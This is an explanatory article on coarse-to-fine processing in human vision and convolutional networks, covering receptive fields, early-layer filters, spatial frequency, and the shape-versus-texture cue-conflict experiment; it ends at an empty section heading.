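# Coarse-to-fine processing in convolutional vision networks and their sensitivity to shape and texture

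## What coarse-to-fine processing means in eyes and in networks

Coarse-to-fine processing means using an image's broad layout before its fine detail. Psychologists developed the idea to describe how people recognise a scene in a fraction of a second. A viewer registers roughly where the large areas of light and dark are, guesses "street" or "beach", and then fills in the details. Researchers have since applied the idea to convolutional networks, a family of image-recognition programs that also serve as models of human sight. These networks can match people's accuracy at naming objects, but they rely more on texture than people do, as Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) note in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*. Perhaps this is because people and networks take in coarse and fine information in different orders. That explanation is hard to test as stated because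 "coarse-to-fine" has several meanings, and in one of them the order of a network's layers is closer to fine-to-coarse.

### How a convolutional network processes an image

A computer stores an image as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it, and adds the products into a single number. Then it slides the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. This operation, called convolution, produces a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the left, anywhere in the image.

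Each layer has many filters. A non-linear step after each filter usually sets negative values to zero, and the next layer's filters then slide over the resulting feature maps instead of the image. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by replacing each small block of values with its maximum or average. The last layers turn the result into a score for each class. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on labelled pictures. Below, "standard network" means one trained in the usual way on sharp photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

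How much of the picture can influence a given unit? The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines a unit's receptive field as all the elements of earlier layers that may affect its value; what matters for shape is the part of that field that lies in the original image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer $l$ has a filter $k_l$ pixels wide that moves $s_l$ pixels at a time (its stride), then after $L$ layers the width is

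$$r = 1 + (k_1 - 1) + (k_2 - 1)\,s_1 + (k_3 - 1)\,s_1 s_2 + \dots + (k_L - 1)\,s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{L-1}$$

Each layer widens a unit's receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, every layer adds two pixels, so units in the first three layers cover 3, 5 and 7 pixels in each direction. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) used this arithmetic to design their VGG networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same patch as one 7×7 layer, but with 27 weights for every 49 in the larger filter, and with three non-linear steps instead of one. Pooling also counts as a layer and makes the receptive field grow faster. A 2×2 pooling step with stride 2 between two 3×3 filters gives a width of 1 + 2 + 1 + (2 × 2) = 8 pixels, compared with 5 for the two filters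 alone.

Araujo and his co-authors calculated that the receptive field grows over the whole network to a width of 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, three widely used networks. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so a late unit in ResNet-50 can in principle draw on the entire image.

In practice, a unit draws mostly on the middle of its receptive field. Central pixels can reach it along many more paths than pixels near the edge, so influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the area with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. An elephant's outline may therefore fit inside the theoretical field while its trunk and tail hardly affect the unit's value. Even where pixels can influence the unit, the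 network may not learn to use them.

### Coarse and fine as spatial frequencies

Vision scientists measure coarseness by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions, and a filter can keep only some of them. The narrowest stripes a digital image can hold take two pixels per cycle, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles. Each cycle is 8 pixels wide at 28 cycles per image and 128 pixels wide, more than half the picture, at 1.75. Both frequencies come from *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023), which divided the range into seven bands, each centred one octave (a doubling) above the last.

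A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cutoff and leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter keeps those above it and leaves thin contours and surface grain on a flat grey background. Researchers don't seem to agree on where to put the cutoff. Wiesmann, Caplette and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization*, found that earlier scene studies had placed the top of the "low" range anywhere from 1.1 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the bottom of the "high" range anywhere from 3.3 to 6. A pattern of 3.5 cycles per degree could therefore count as coarse in one study and fine in another. Cycles per degree also change when the viewer steps back, but cycles per image do not. Because a network has no viewing distance, cycles per image is the natural unit for comparing networks with human vision.

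The division between low and high spatial frequencies only partly matches the division between shape and texture (a repeating surface pattern such as fur or weave). Kauffmann, Ramanoël and Peyrin (2014), in *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception*, associate low frequencies with the global shape and structure of a scene. But they associate high frequencies with the edges and borders of objects, and they allow that both ranges may carry global form. For example, most of a line drawing survives a high-pass filter because its lines are thin, and the filtered image still shows the overall outline. The patches on a cow are a surface pattern, but they are broad enough to survive a good deal of blurring.

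Receptive-field size is also distinct from the scale of detail a unit processes. A unit with a wide receptive field can respond to fine texture spread across it. A 3-pixel filter passes gradual changes in brightness to the next layer, but it covers too little of the image to detect the shape they form.

### The evidence from people

Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, proposed that the visual system works from global structure towards detail, so that a scene is "decomposed rather than built up". Earlier demonstrations had offered some support for this. In one of Navon's own, people glimpsed a clock with Greek letters for hour marks and sleeved arms for hands. Everyone recognised the clock, but their recognition of the details was below chance. However, a clock is more familiar than its odd parts and easier to guess. Navon wanted wholes and parts that were equally easy to recognise and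 could not be guessed from each other, so he built large letters out of small ones, such as a large H made of small S's.

In the first two of Navon's four experiments, people listened to spoken letter names and pressed a key for each while one of these figures flashed on a screen. Only the large letter interfered with their answers. In the third, they had to identify either the large letter or the small ones. The small letters did not affect recognition of the large one, but a conflicting large letter hindered responses to the small ones. In the fourth, people shown pairs of simple geometric patterns detected global differences more often than local ones. Navon called the effect global precedence. He later reported in *The forest revisited* (Navon, 1981) that the size of the effect, and even its presence, depends on how large the figure appears and where it falls on the retina.

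Navon's figures contrast wholes with parts, and only indirectly low frequencies with high. Hybrid images test frequency directly. In *From Blobs to Boundary Edges*, Schyns and Oliva (1994) superimposed the low frequencies of one scene on the high frequencies of another, such as a blurred city under the sharp contours of a highway. People saw a hybrid for 30 or 150 milliseconds and then judged whether a normal photograph matched it. Their judgements mostly followed the coarse scene at 30 milliseconds and the fine one at 150. *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures* reports that people also did well in the control conditions, which included pictures containing only high frequencies. The fine detail was therefore available to them in the short exposures, but they relied on the coarse content when the two competed.

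Anatomy may explain why coarse information is processed first. Kauffmann and colleagues describe two routes from the eye, a fast magnocellular pathway that carries low frequencies and a slower parvocellular pathway that carries high ones. They favour an account in which the coarse signal reaches frontal and parietal areas early, and feedback from there guides the analysis of detail in the visual cortex. Recordings from monkeys are consistent with at least the timing. In *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025) recorded 266 neurons in an area important for object recognition while two macaques viewed filtered pictures. From the neurons' activity they could identify the coarsest of five frequency bands about 85 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the finest after about 97. The share of frequency-selective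 neurons that responded most to the finest band also rose, from some 16% in the first 100 milliseconds of the response to 47% in the next 100.

### How general the order is

Schyns and Oliva's data included exceptions to coarse-to-fine processing. In a second experiment, they showed two hybrids in quick succession, so that one scene ran from coarse to fine and another from fine to coarse. People more often reported the coarse-to-fine scene, but in 29% of the sequences they reported the other. Oliva and Schyns (1997), in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?*, then argued that the task can decide which scale people use. People categorised hybrids by their fine content after practice in which only the fine scale was informative, and by their coarse content after practice in which only the coarse scale was. With hybrid faces, the two researchers found that people used high frequencies to judge whether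 a face had an expression, and low frequencies to judge which emotion it was.

Later experiments gave conflicting results even on similar-sounding tasks. In *Is Coarse-to-Fine Strategy Sensitive to Normal Aging?*, Musel, Chauvin and colleagues (2012) showed participants 150-millisecond films of a single scene in six frequency bands, ordered from low to high (coarse-to-fine) or from high to low. Participants judged whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. Young adults took 554 milliseconds on average with coarse-to-fine films and 571 with the reverse order, a small but reliable difference. Across young and older participants together, the coarse-to-fine advantage appeared for outdoor scenes (607 against 638 milliseconds) but not for indoor ones (632 in both orders), though the dependence on scene type was significant only in the older group.

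A film of this kind shows which imposed order people handle better, which may differ from the order they follow without one. Wiesmann and colleagues tried to measure the order people follow on their own. They showed 90 people short clips that revealed random frequencies at random moments, then worked out statistically which frequencies led to correct answers at each moment. For telling kitchens from bedrooms and other rooms, the useful frequencies peaked at 20, then 32, then 33 cycles per image, which is roughly coarse-to-fine. For telling mountains, forests, coasts and fields apart, the peaks fell from 21 to 11 to 3. For telling indoor from outdoor scenes, they rose from 12 to 22, then fell to 10.

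Differences between the outdoor pictures may explain why this result appears to contradict Musel's. The earlier study showed streets and other man-made scenes, whose ground and sky form a stable coarse layout. In the later study, mountains drove most of the pattern, and a jagged ridge is easy to recognize from fine detail. The later result is also weak, because neither the indoor nor the outdoor task showed a significant trend over time on its own. *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, a 2017 study of scene-selective visual cortex, states its finding in its title. That finding bears more on content than on timing, since high frequencies can carry most of what identifies a scene and still arrive after low ones.

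Wiesmann and colleagues draw a distinction that fits most of these findings. The speed of the brain's pathways may fix the order in which it processes frequencies, while the order in which people use them for a decision varies with the task. There is decent evidence that coarse information arrives early, but not that people always use it first when making a decision.

### Four orders under one name

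| Order | Earlier | Later | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one glance | Low frequencies, in many tasks | High frequencies | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
| Across layers | Small regions of the image | Large regions | One pass through the network |
| Across training | Depends on the network and on the pictures shown | The same | Many passes through the training set |
| Across childhood | Blurred vision | Sharp vision | Months to years |

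The human experiments above concern a single glance, which has no equivalent in a purely feedforward network, where signals travel only from input to output. Such a network receives every frequency in the picture at once, and its first layer processes them all in the same step, with no fast route for the coarse ones. The network produces class scores only after the last layer, so it gives no provisional answer that finer information could later correct.

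Successive layers of a convolutional network respond to larger and larger regions, from patches a few pixels wide to the whole picture. If the order of layers stands in for time, this is the "building up" that Navon argued against. Shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers in networks such as ResNet, do not reverse the order. The quickest route through the network is the most local one, because a shorter path passes through fewer filters and so covers a smaller region. Networks with feedback or recurrent connections do have a time course, so they can at least be compared with a glance.

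Coarse-to-fine can also describe the order in which a network learns during training. Subramanian and colleagues mention that neural networks have a bias towards learning low-frequency functions. This may not be coarse-to-fine learning, because "frequency" here describes how sharply a network's output changes as its input changes. A network could learn a smooth function that depends on fine detail, such as the texture of fur. Luo and colleagues observed that some deep networks with common random starting weights begin with a small effective receptive field, which grows as they learn. Researchers can also impose a coarse-to-fine order, for instance by training on blurred images first.

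The usual motive for doing so is that infants see poorly at first and their vision sharpens as they grow. This development is different from the coarse-to-fine order within a single glance, but the same infant can show both. Kauffmann and colleagues cite an experiment that found a coarse-to-fine preference in infants aged seven to eight months, whose sight is still developing.

### The explanation as a chain of claims

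The proposal that some such ordering accounts for how networks use shape and texture needs four claims to hold together:

1. The filters in a network's early layers respond more strongly to some spatial frequencies than to others.
2. Those frequencies carry mainly texture, or mainly shape.
3. The network's final decisions follow the information that those frequencies carry.
4. Its characteristic errors follow from that reliance.

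Subramanian and colleagues give a reason to take the chain of claims seriously. They compared 14 people with 76 networks and suggest that differences in the frequencies each uses may explain two known differences between them. The first is shape bias, or how often an observer answers by shape when an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. The second is resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a network misclassify an image. Their evidence is correlational and comes from whole networks, so it bears mostly on the third and fourth claims and doesn't show whether the early filters are responsible.

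The step from the first claim to the second looks the weakest. Early filters mostly respond to edges and stripes of particular directions and widths, and an edge may belong to a strand of a cat's fur or to the cat's outline. The two can be identical at a scale of a few pixels. They differ in how the edges line up over larger distances, which only later layers have receptive fields wide enough to detect. If those layers assemble outlines, a network whose first layer responds most to fine detail could still classify by global shape.

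## What the early layers respond to

The proposed explanation starts with the claim that filters in a network's early layers respond more strongly to some spatial frequencies than to others. A looser version of the claim is that early layers register edges and orientations before finer gradations. Working through one filter by hand makes both versions easier to judge.

### One filter, worked by hand

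A 3×3 filter with three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), subtracts the brightness of the left column from the brightness of the right column at each position. In this example, black is 0, white is 1, and all three rows of the image patch are the same.

- On a sharp step, (0, 0, 1), each row gives 1, so the filter's value is 3.
- On a gentle ramp, (0, 0.1, 0.2), each row gives 0.2, so the value is 0.6.
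- On fine stripes, (1, 0, 1), the outer pixels cancel and the value is 0.

The filter's output for the step is five times its output for the ramp, so it responds more strongly to edges than to gradual changes in brightness. It responds to only some edges, because a horizontal edge has the same brightness on the left and right and gives an output of 0.

A later layer could still recover the ramp by adding neighbouring values. If the ramp continues at the same rate until it reaches white, it is ten pixels long. As the filter slides along it, the value is 0.6 at nine positions and 0.3 at each end, which adds up to 6. A sharp step from black to white gives 3 at each of two neighbouring positions, which also adds up to 6.

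The fine stripes alternate at every pixel, the highest possible frequency, and the filter gives them the same value as a blank patch. For smooth vertical stripes that go from black to white and back over $p$ pixels, the filter's highest value is $3\sin(2\pi/p)$. That is 0 for a cycle of 2 pixels, 3 for 4 pixels, 2.1 for 8 pixels and only 0.15 for 128 pixels. A filter like this is called bandpass, because it passes a middle band of frequencies and weakens those on either side. The band is "middle" relative to the size of the filter. A 4-pixel cycle repeats 56 times across an image 224 pixels wide, so it is fine detail relative to the whole image.

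Real networks rely heavily on filters this simple. Any 3×3 filter is a weighted sum of nine basic patterns, and the three smoothest are a uniform filter, the left-right filter above and its up-down counterpart. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025) trained networks whose filters could combine only those three patterns. A ResNet kept 94% of its usual accuracy, and VGG16 kept 92%.

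### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Researchers have examined the early layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet, unusually closely. The first five layers contain 1,056 units, counting each filter as one unit however many positions it is applied to. Researchers sorted these units into families by looking at synthetic images and photographs that excite each one, and at the weights that connect it to other layers. Some families are just convenient groupings, and the researchers spent only a few minutes on some units.

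| Layer | Units | Widest receptive field | Edges, outlines and parts | Surfaces and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 7 pixels | Oriented filters | Colour contrast |
| 2 | 64 | 11 pixels | Position-tolerant oriented filters | Colour contrast |
| 3 | 192 | 19 pixels | Lines, tiny curves, corners | Hatching, coarse and fine textures |
| 4 | 256 | 59 pixels | Curves, small circles, triangles | Beginnings of fur, absence of colour |
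| 5 | 480 | 91 pixels | Object boundaries, spirals, crude heads | Fur with a direction, colour spots |

Oriented filters in the first layer nearly always come in pairs, one the negative of the other. The filter in the worked example gives −3 on an edge that is bright on the left, and the network's non-linearity sets this to zero. The negative filter gives 3, so the edge is still detected. Second-layer units add up both members of such pairs, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker, and they tolerate small shifts in its position. Neuroscientists call similar cells in the visual cortex complex cells.

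Units first combine oriented pieces across space in the third layer. About a quarter of the units there respond to a single longer line, and others join short segments into tiny curves or corners. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of the later units that build on these, describes curve detection as a modest step from oriented filters, although the network's method is quite sophisticated. In the fourth layer, curves combine into small circles. In the fifth, units respond to object boundaries by combining several cues.

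Texture detectors develop alongside these. Units for hatching and other repeating patterns appear in the third layer, together with the first lines and curves. In the fourth layer, some units respond to patches of fur. The fifth layer combines those patches into detectors for fur that parts in a particular way, which are useful because ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs. *Feature Visualization*, a gallery of synthetic images for this network, describes the fifth layer's textures as more complex than the fourth's but "still very local". Shape and texture detectors therefore first appear in the same layer, though counting detectors doesn't measure how much shape or texture each layer encodes.

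Some early units can't be clearly classed as responding to shape or to texture. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet 362 simple white shapes that neuroscientists had used to study monkey neurons that respond to the curvature of an outline. Pospisil and colleagues then looked at which parts of photographs excited the ten units in each layer that behaved most like those neurons. In the second layer, lines on a bedspread or a chair cushion excited these units as much as the edges of objects did. From the third layer to the fifth, the units more often responded to pieces of an object's border, such as the lower edge of a dog's paw. One fifth-layer unit responded to the tips of wolves' ears and the tips of steeples.

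The researchers chose units that responded well to outlines, so their examples can't show how common such units are. But the examples show that a unit can respond most strongly to a particular bend or corner without distinguishing an object's outline from a pattern on its surface.

Studying units one by one can also mislead, because a network may spread one feature over several units or use one unit for several features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) therefore applied a sparse autoencoder to the same five layers. This method rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a larger learned set. Gorton found curve detectors for directions that no single unit covered. The method also split a fifth-layer unit, which had seemed to respond to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

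Gorton's results also suggest that edges appear to come before gradations partly because of the method of inspection. Single units that respond to smooth changes in brightness form recognisable families in the later of the five layers, which would fit that order. However, the sparse autoencoder found a fairly clean brightness-gradient detector in the second layer. The single unit most involved in it could not be classified because it also responded to colour contrast and oriented patterns. Gorton notes that these are early examples rather than a systematic survey.

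### Units that compare fine with coarse

Fifteen units in the fourth layer respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives examples such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background. The units also respond where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so they don't strictly detect object boundaries. To check what the units respond to, the researchers made artificial images with one finely patterned half and one coarsely patterned half, then varied the direction of the divide and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of directions, and together the units covered every direction.

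Some units detect fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Most of their strongest inputs from the third layer come from two groups of units, one that responds to high-frequency textures and one that responds to low-frequency textures. A detector for "fine on the left, smooth on the right" has positive weights from the high-frequency group on the left and negative weights from the same group on the right. The signs are reversed for the low-frequency group. All the detectors use the same two groups, in different spatial arrangements.

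The fifth layer uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 fifth-layer units with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries. Many respond to a change between fine and coarse texture regardless of which side is fine. Strong negative weights are also useful, because the absence of a change in texture is evidence that a surface continues. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks.

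These circuits are a problem for the explanation's second claim, that a given band of frequencies carries mainly shape or mainly texture, because they use high-frequency texture to help locate an outline. The network also has both the coarse and fine signals in the same layer and compares them directly, with neither arriving first.

### Why networks learn oriented filters

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) notes that oriented filters appear in the first layer of convolutional networks in a wide range of settings. The standard explanation is that photographs contain many contours at different angles and scales, and training produces filters that match them. If so, the filters might show which features of a photograph the network relies on.

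Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on photographs. It starts from what convolution does to a wave. If $h$ is any filter and $u$ is the frequency of the wave, then

$$\int e^{iu(x-a)}\,h(a)\,da = e^{iux}\int e^{-iua}\,h(a)\,da$$

The integral on the right is a number, so the convolution returns the same wave, only stronger or weaker and perhaps shifted. Waves are therefore the natural components for describing convolutions. But a wave extends over the whole image, while a filter covers a small patch. Multiplying the wave by a bell curve makes it local and produces an oriented bandpass filter, which looks like a few stripes that fade out from the centre.

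Hadji and Wildes's theory predicts oriented filters in every layer, whatever the training images. In support, they cite work from 1986 in which a network trained on random noise developed such filters. They then fitted the formula for a fading wave to every filter in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The fits were generally close, and closer after the first layer. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in later ones. Random noise of 6% would cause an error of about 0.04.

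This evidence is less decisive than it looks, because a 3×3 filter has only nine weights, and a formula with several adjustable values can fit nine numbers fairly easily. The theory explains why wave-like filters would be convenient, but it doesn't explain why training should find them, because waves pass through every filter in this way, including filters that look nothing like waves. It also doesn't predict which frequencies a network will favour, because waves of all frequencies have this property.

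*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) partly explains the first-layer filters of networks trained without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures. Shifting a picture moves its component waves but leaves their strengths unchanged, so those strengths are useful for recognising the altered copy. Torralba and Weiss proved that, for a certain set of alterations, a small network whose first-layer filters are pure waves achieves the best possible result.

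The proof requires only that the images have the same statistics at every position, so it also covers fractal noise and random overlapping shapes. Networks trained on such images did learn striped filters. Image content mainly affects how much weight each frequency gets, because the ideal network gives less weight to the frequencies that are strongest in its training images. The proofs cover networks with a single layer of filters, so they don't prove the same for a deep network trained on labelled photographs. But they make it doubtful that striped filters indicate anything specific to recognising objects.

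### Which frequencies the first layer favours

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how sensitive the whole first layer is to each frequency. They broke small image patches down into their principal components, a standard set of patterns that each contain a narrow range of frequencies. The layer's sensitivity to a component $u_i$ is the root mean square of its match with the $K$ filters $w_k$:

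$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^{T}u_i)^2}$$

Before training, the sensitivity is about the same at all frequencies. After training, it peaks at intermediate frequencies and falls off on both sides, as in the worked filter. Profiles from networks of the same design with different random starting weights correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, and those from VGG and ResNet networks still correlated at 0.80 to 0.92.

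Two experiments by Chowers and Weiss contradict the idea that this consistency arises because intermediate frequencies are the best ones for recognising objects. The idea is plausible because very high frequencies are often noise and very low ones often reflect the lighting. In the first experiment, they froze the first layer of deep VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the rest on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Accuracy hardly changed, because later layers compensated. In the second, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which leave no object categories to learn. The profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from networks trained on the true labels.

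They found a better explanation in a simplified network with one layer of filters and no non-linear step. Let $\lambda_i$ be the typical strength of component $i$ in the training patches, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the number of training steps. Apart from a constant and a small random term, the sensitivity is

$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

Low frequencies are strong in photographs, so they have a large $\lambda_i$. With invented strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 for coarse, intermediate and fine components, and a learning rate of 0.005, the formula gives these relative sensitivities:

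| Training steps | Coarse | Intermediate | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Training first changes the filters along the strongest components, then gradually along the weaker ones. With unlimited training, sensitivity would become inversely proportional to strength, which would even out the image's frequencies, an effect called whitening. Real training stops earlier, so sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. With $t$ chosen to give the best match, the formula's correlation with the profiles of real networks was about 0.9 or higher. Trained first layers also reduced the redundancy between neighbouring positions, as the formula predicts. At a distance of 10 pixels, the correlation fell from over 0.5 in the image to about 0.2 in the feature maps.

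This coarse-to-fine order occurs across training, not across layers. It describes how the filters' weights grow in a model that doesn't account for what the labels mean, so it doesn't show that the network learns to recognise objects by their broad shape first.

The formula assumes that the strength of a component is unrelated to an image's label. Chowers and Weiss found this to be nearly true of CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. When they broke the assumption by sorting CIFAR-10 images into classes according to the strength of one component, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched. A first layer can therefore adapt to a frequency that predicts the label, though frequencies in ordinary photographs seem to predict it only weakly.

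The frozen-layer test measured only accuracy and training loss, and two networks with equal accuracy could still use shape and texture differently. Even so, the test weakens the case for inferring how a network makes decisions from its early filters. If later layers can make up for random filters, the frequencies the first layer responds to most strongly need not be the ones that affect decisions, so researchers have to measure the latter separately.

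### Strong responses and smooth filters

How strongly a filter responds depends on the image as well as on the filter's own sensitivity. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet from different starting weights and recorded the average activity of every unit. In the first layer, the low-frequency filters were much more active on average than the high-frequency ones, probably because natural images contain more power at low frequencies.

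A first layer can be most sensitive to the intermediate component and still respond most strongly to the coarse one, because its response also depends on the strength of each component. In the example above, multiplying each sensitivity after 1,000 steps by the strength of its component gives responses of about 1.0 for coarse, 0.99 for intermediate and 0.05 for fine. So if "responds more strongly" refers to the values that a first layer passes on for a typical photograph, the layer responds more strongly to coarse information than to fine.

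Filters in later layers become smoother during training. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) split the 3×3 filters of VGG networks into nine patterns ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. Training on ImageNet shifted the filters towards the smooth patterns in every layer except the first, and training on CIFAR-10 did so in layers two to six of eight. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* similarly describes the filters of a VGG-11 network as rather smooth and redundant. That network had 7×7 filters, which are easier to inspect.

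Only the first layer filters the image itself. Later filters slide over feature maps, where a smooth filter averages neighbouring values. If a map marks where fine fur is present, averaging it keeps the fact that there is fur but blurs its exact position. Earlier layers have already used the fine detail to detect the fur, so smooth later filters don't show that the network moves from fine detail to broad layout. Tomasini and colleagues interpret the smoothing as a way to make the network less sensitive to small shifts and distortions of the image.

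### Simple to composite is a different order

First-layer filters respond strongly to steep changes in brightness, and many respond only to changes in certain directions. The network later assembles curves and outlines from these edges. The claim that early layers register edges and orientations before finer gradations is therefore right about edges, but a gentle gradation is coarse information because it has a low spatial frequency. If edges came before gradations, the order would run from fine to coarse.

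The first layer processes all spatial frequencies in one step, so it has little coarse-to-fine order. Its filters for colour contrast and low frequencies work alongside the narrow oriented ones, but no filter covers enough of the image to represent the image's broad layout.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) is more favourable to oriented filters. It describes 64 first-layer filters in a ResNet-34 as retaining the steep edges that make up shape while suppressing "unstructured high-frequency texture". Unstructured texture, such as random speckle, has no consistent direction, so an oriented filter averages much of it away. Structured textures such as fur, wood grain and woven cloth do have a direction, and they can excite the filter as much as an outline does.

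In *The Shape of Events*, a network trained with the aim of making it rely more on edges had first-layer filters about as smooth as an ordinary network's, with a spatial correlation of 0.398 compared with 0.391. The paper therefore locates the mechanism behind shape bias in the representation as a whole rather than in the first layer alone.

Whether a feature is simple or composite does not determine whether it is coarse or fine. In InceptionV1, one fifth-layer unit seems to detect whiskers that point left, a composite feature that depends on some of the thinnest lines in the picture. A colour-contrast filter in the first layer is about as simple as a feature can be, but it can respond along the edge of a broad patch of sky. Blurring a photograph of a cat on a lawn preserves the contrast between orange fur and green grass but removes nearly all the detail that the whisker detector responds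 to.

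## The test with conflicting shape and texture

Until about 2018, many researchers believed that a convolutional network combines edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, then recognises the object by its shape. The progression in InceptionV1 from edges to curves and object boundaries fits this view. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called it the shape hypothesis and tested it against the texture hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns matter more to these networks than global shape.

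Some evidence supported the shape hypothesis. Pictures of what activates late layers often showed object parts, and one earlier study found that networks, like children, relied more on an object's shape than on its colour. But that study didn't test texture, and other results suggested that networks relied on it. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled them into textures with no overall shape, but they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture.

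BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of the image. With patches 33 pixels wide, a BagNet included the right ImageNet label among its five best guesses 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Even with 9-pixel patches, the figure was 70%. So a network can do well on ImageNet without using whole shapes, though this doesn't prove that ordinary networks don't use them.

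### How the experiment worked

Geirhos and colleagues defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a picture filled with bottles is a texture, although a single bottle is not.

The researchers first used images without conflicting shape and texture. People and networks correctly named almost all of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was larger for line drawings. However, the networks had trained on photographs, so they may have failed because drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted more natural-looking images in which shape and texture conflicted.

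They made these images by style transfer, a technique that uses a trained network to combine the content of one picture with the style of another. Suppose $F_{ip}$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $p$. Style transfer summarises a texture by multiplying pairs of feature maps and adding up the results over all positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$$

Each value in $G$ is high when two features tend to occur in the same places, but it is a sum over the whole image, so it doesn't record where those places are. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature maps resemble those of a photograph of an object and its values of $G$ resemble those of a texture picture. One image made this way shows a cat with the skin of an elephant.

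The experiment used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, clock and elephant. There were five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total (16 × 16 × 5). The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. All four networks in the main test had correctly classified every source picture, so they could recognise each cue on its own.

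Ten people saw all 1,280 images. In each trial:

1. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze.
2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds. (The paper's main text gives 300, but only the appendix's figure of 200 fits the stated length of a trial.)
3. Visual noise replaced it for 200 milliseconds, to limit feedback in the brain and make the comparison with feedforward networks fairer.
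4. The person had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons.

The researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks received the same images, and the researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

An exposure of 200 milliseconds is long enough for people to take in both coarse and fine information. The test therefore shows which cue decided their answer, but not which one they processed first.

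### The scoring rule

An answer counts only if it matches the image's shape category or its texture category. If $n_s$ is the number of shape answers and $n_t$ the number of texture answers, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

A score of 100% means every counted answer followed shape, and 0% means every one followed texture. The table applies the formula to invented counts for 1,200 images.

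| Invented observer | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 900 | 40 | 260 | 95.7% |
| Network A | 180 | 620 | 400 | 22.5% |
| Network B | 18 | 62 | 1,120 | 22.5% |
| Network C | 180 | 310 | 710 | 36.7% |

Network B gives a tenth as many answers matching either shape or texture as network A, but has the same shape bias. Network C has a higher shape bias than A because it gives half as many texture answers, though it gives no more shape answers. It therefore helps to read the shape bias alongside the number of answers that matched either cue.

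### The scores in 2018

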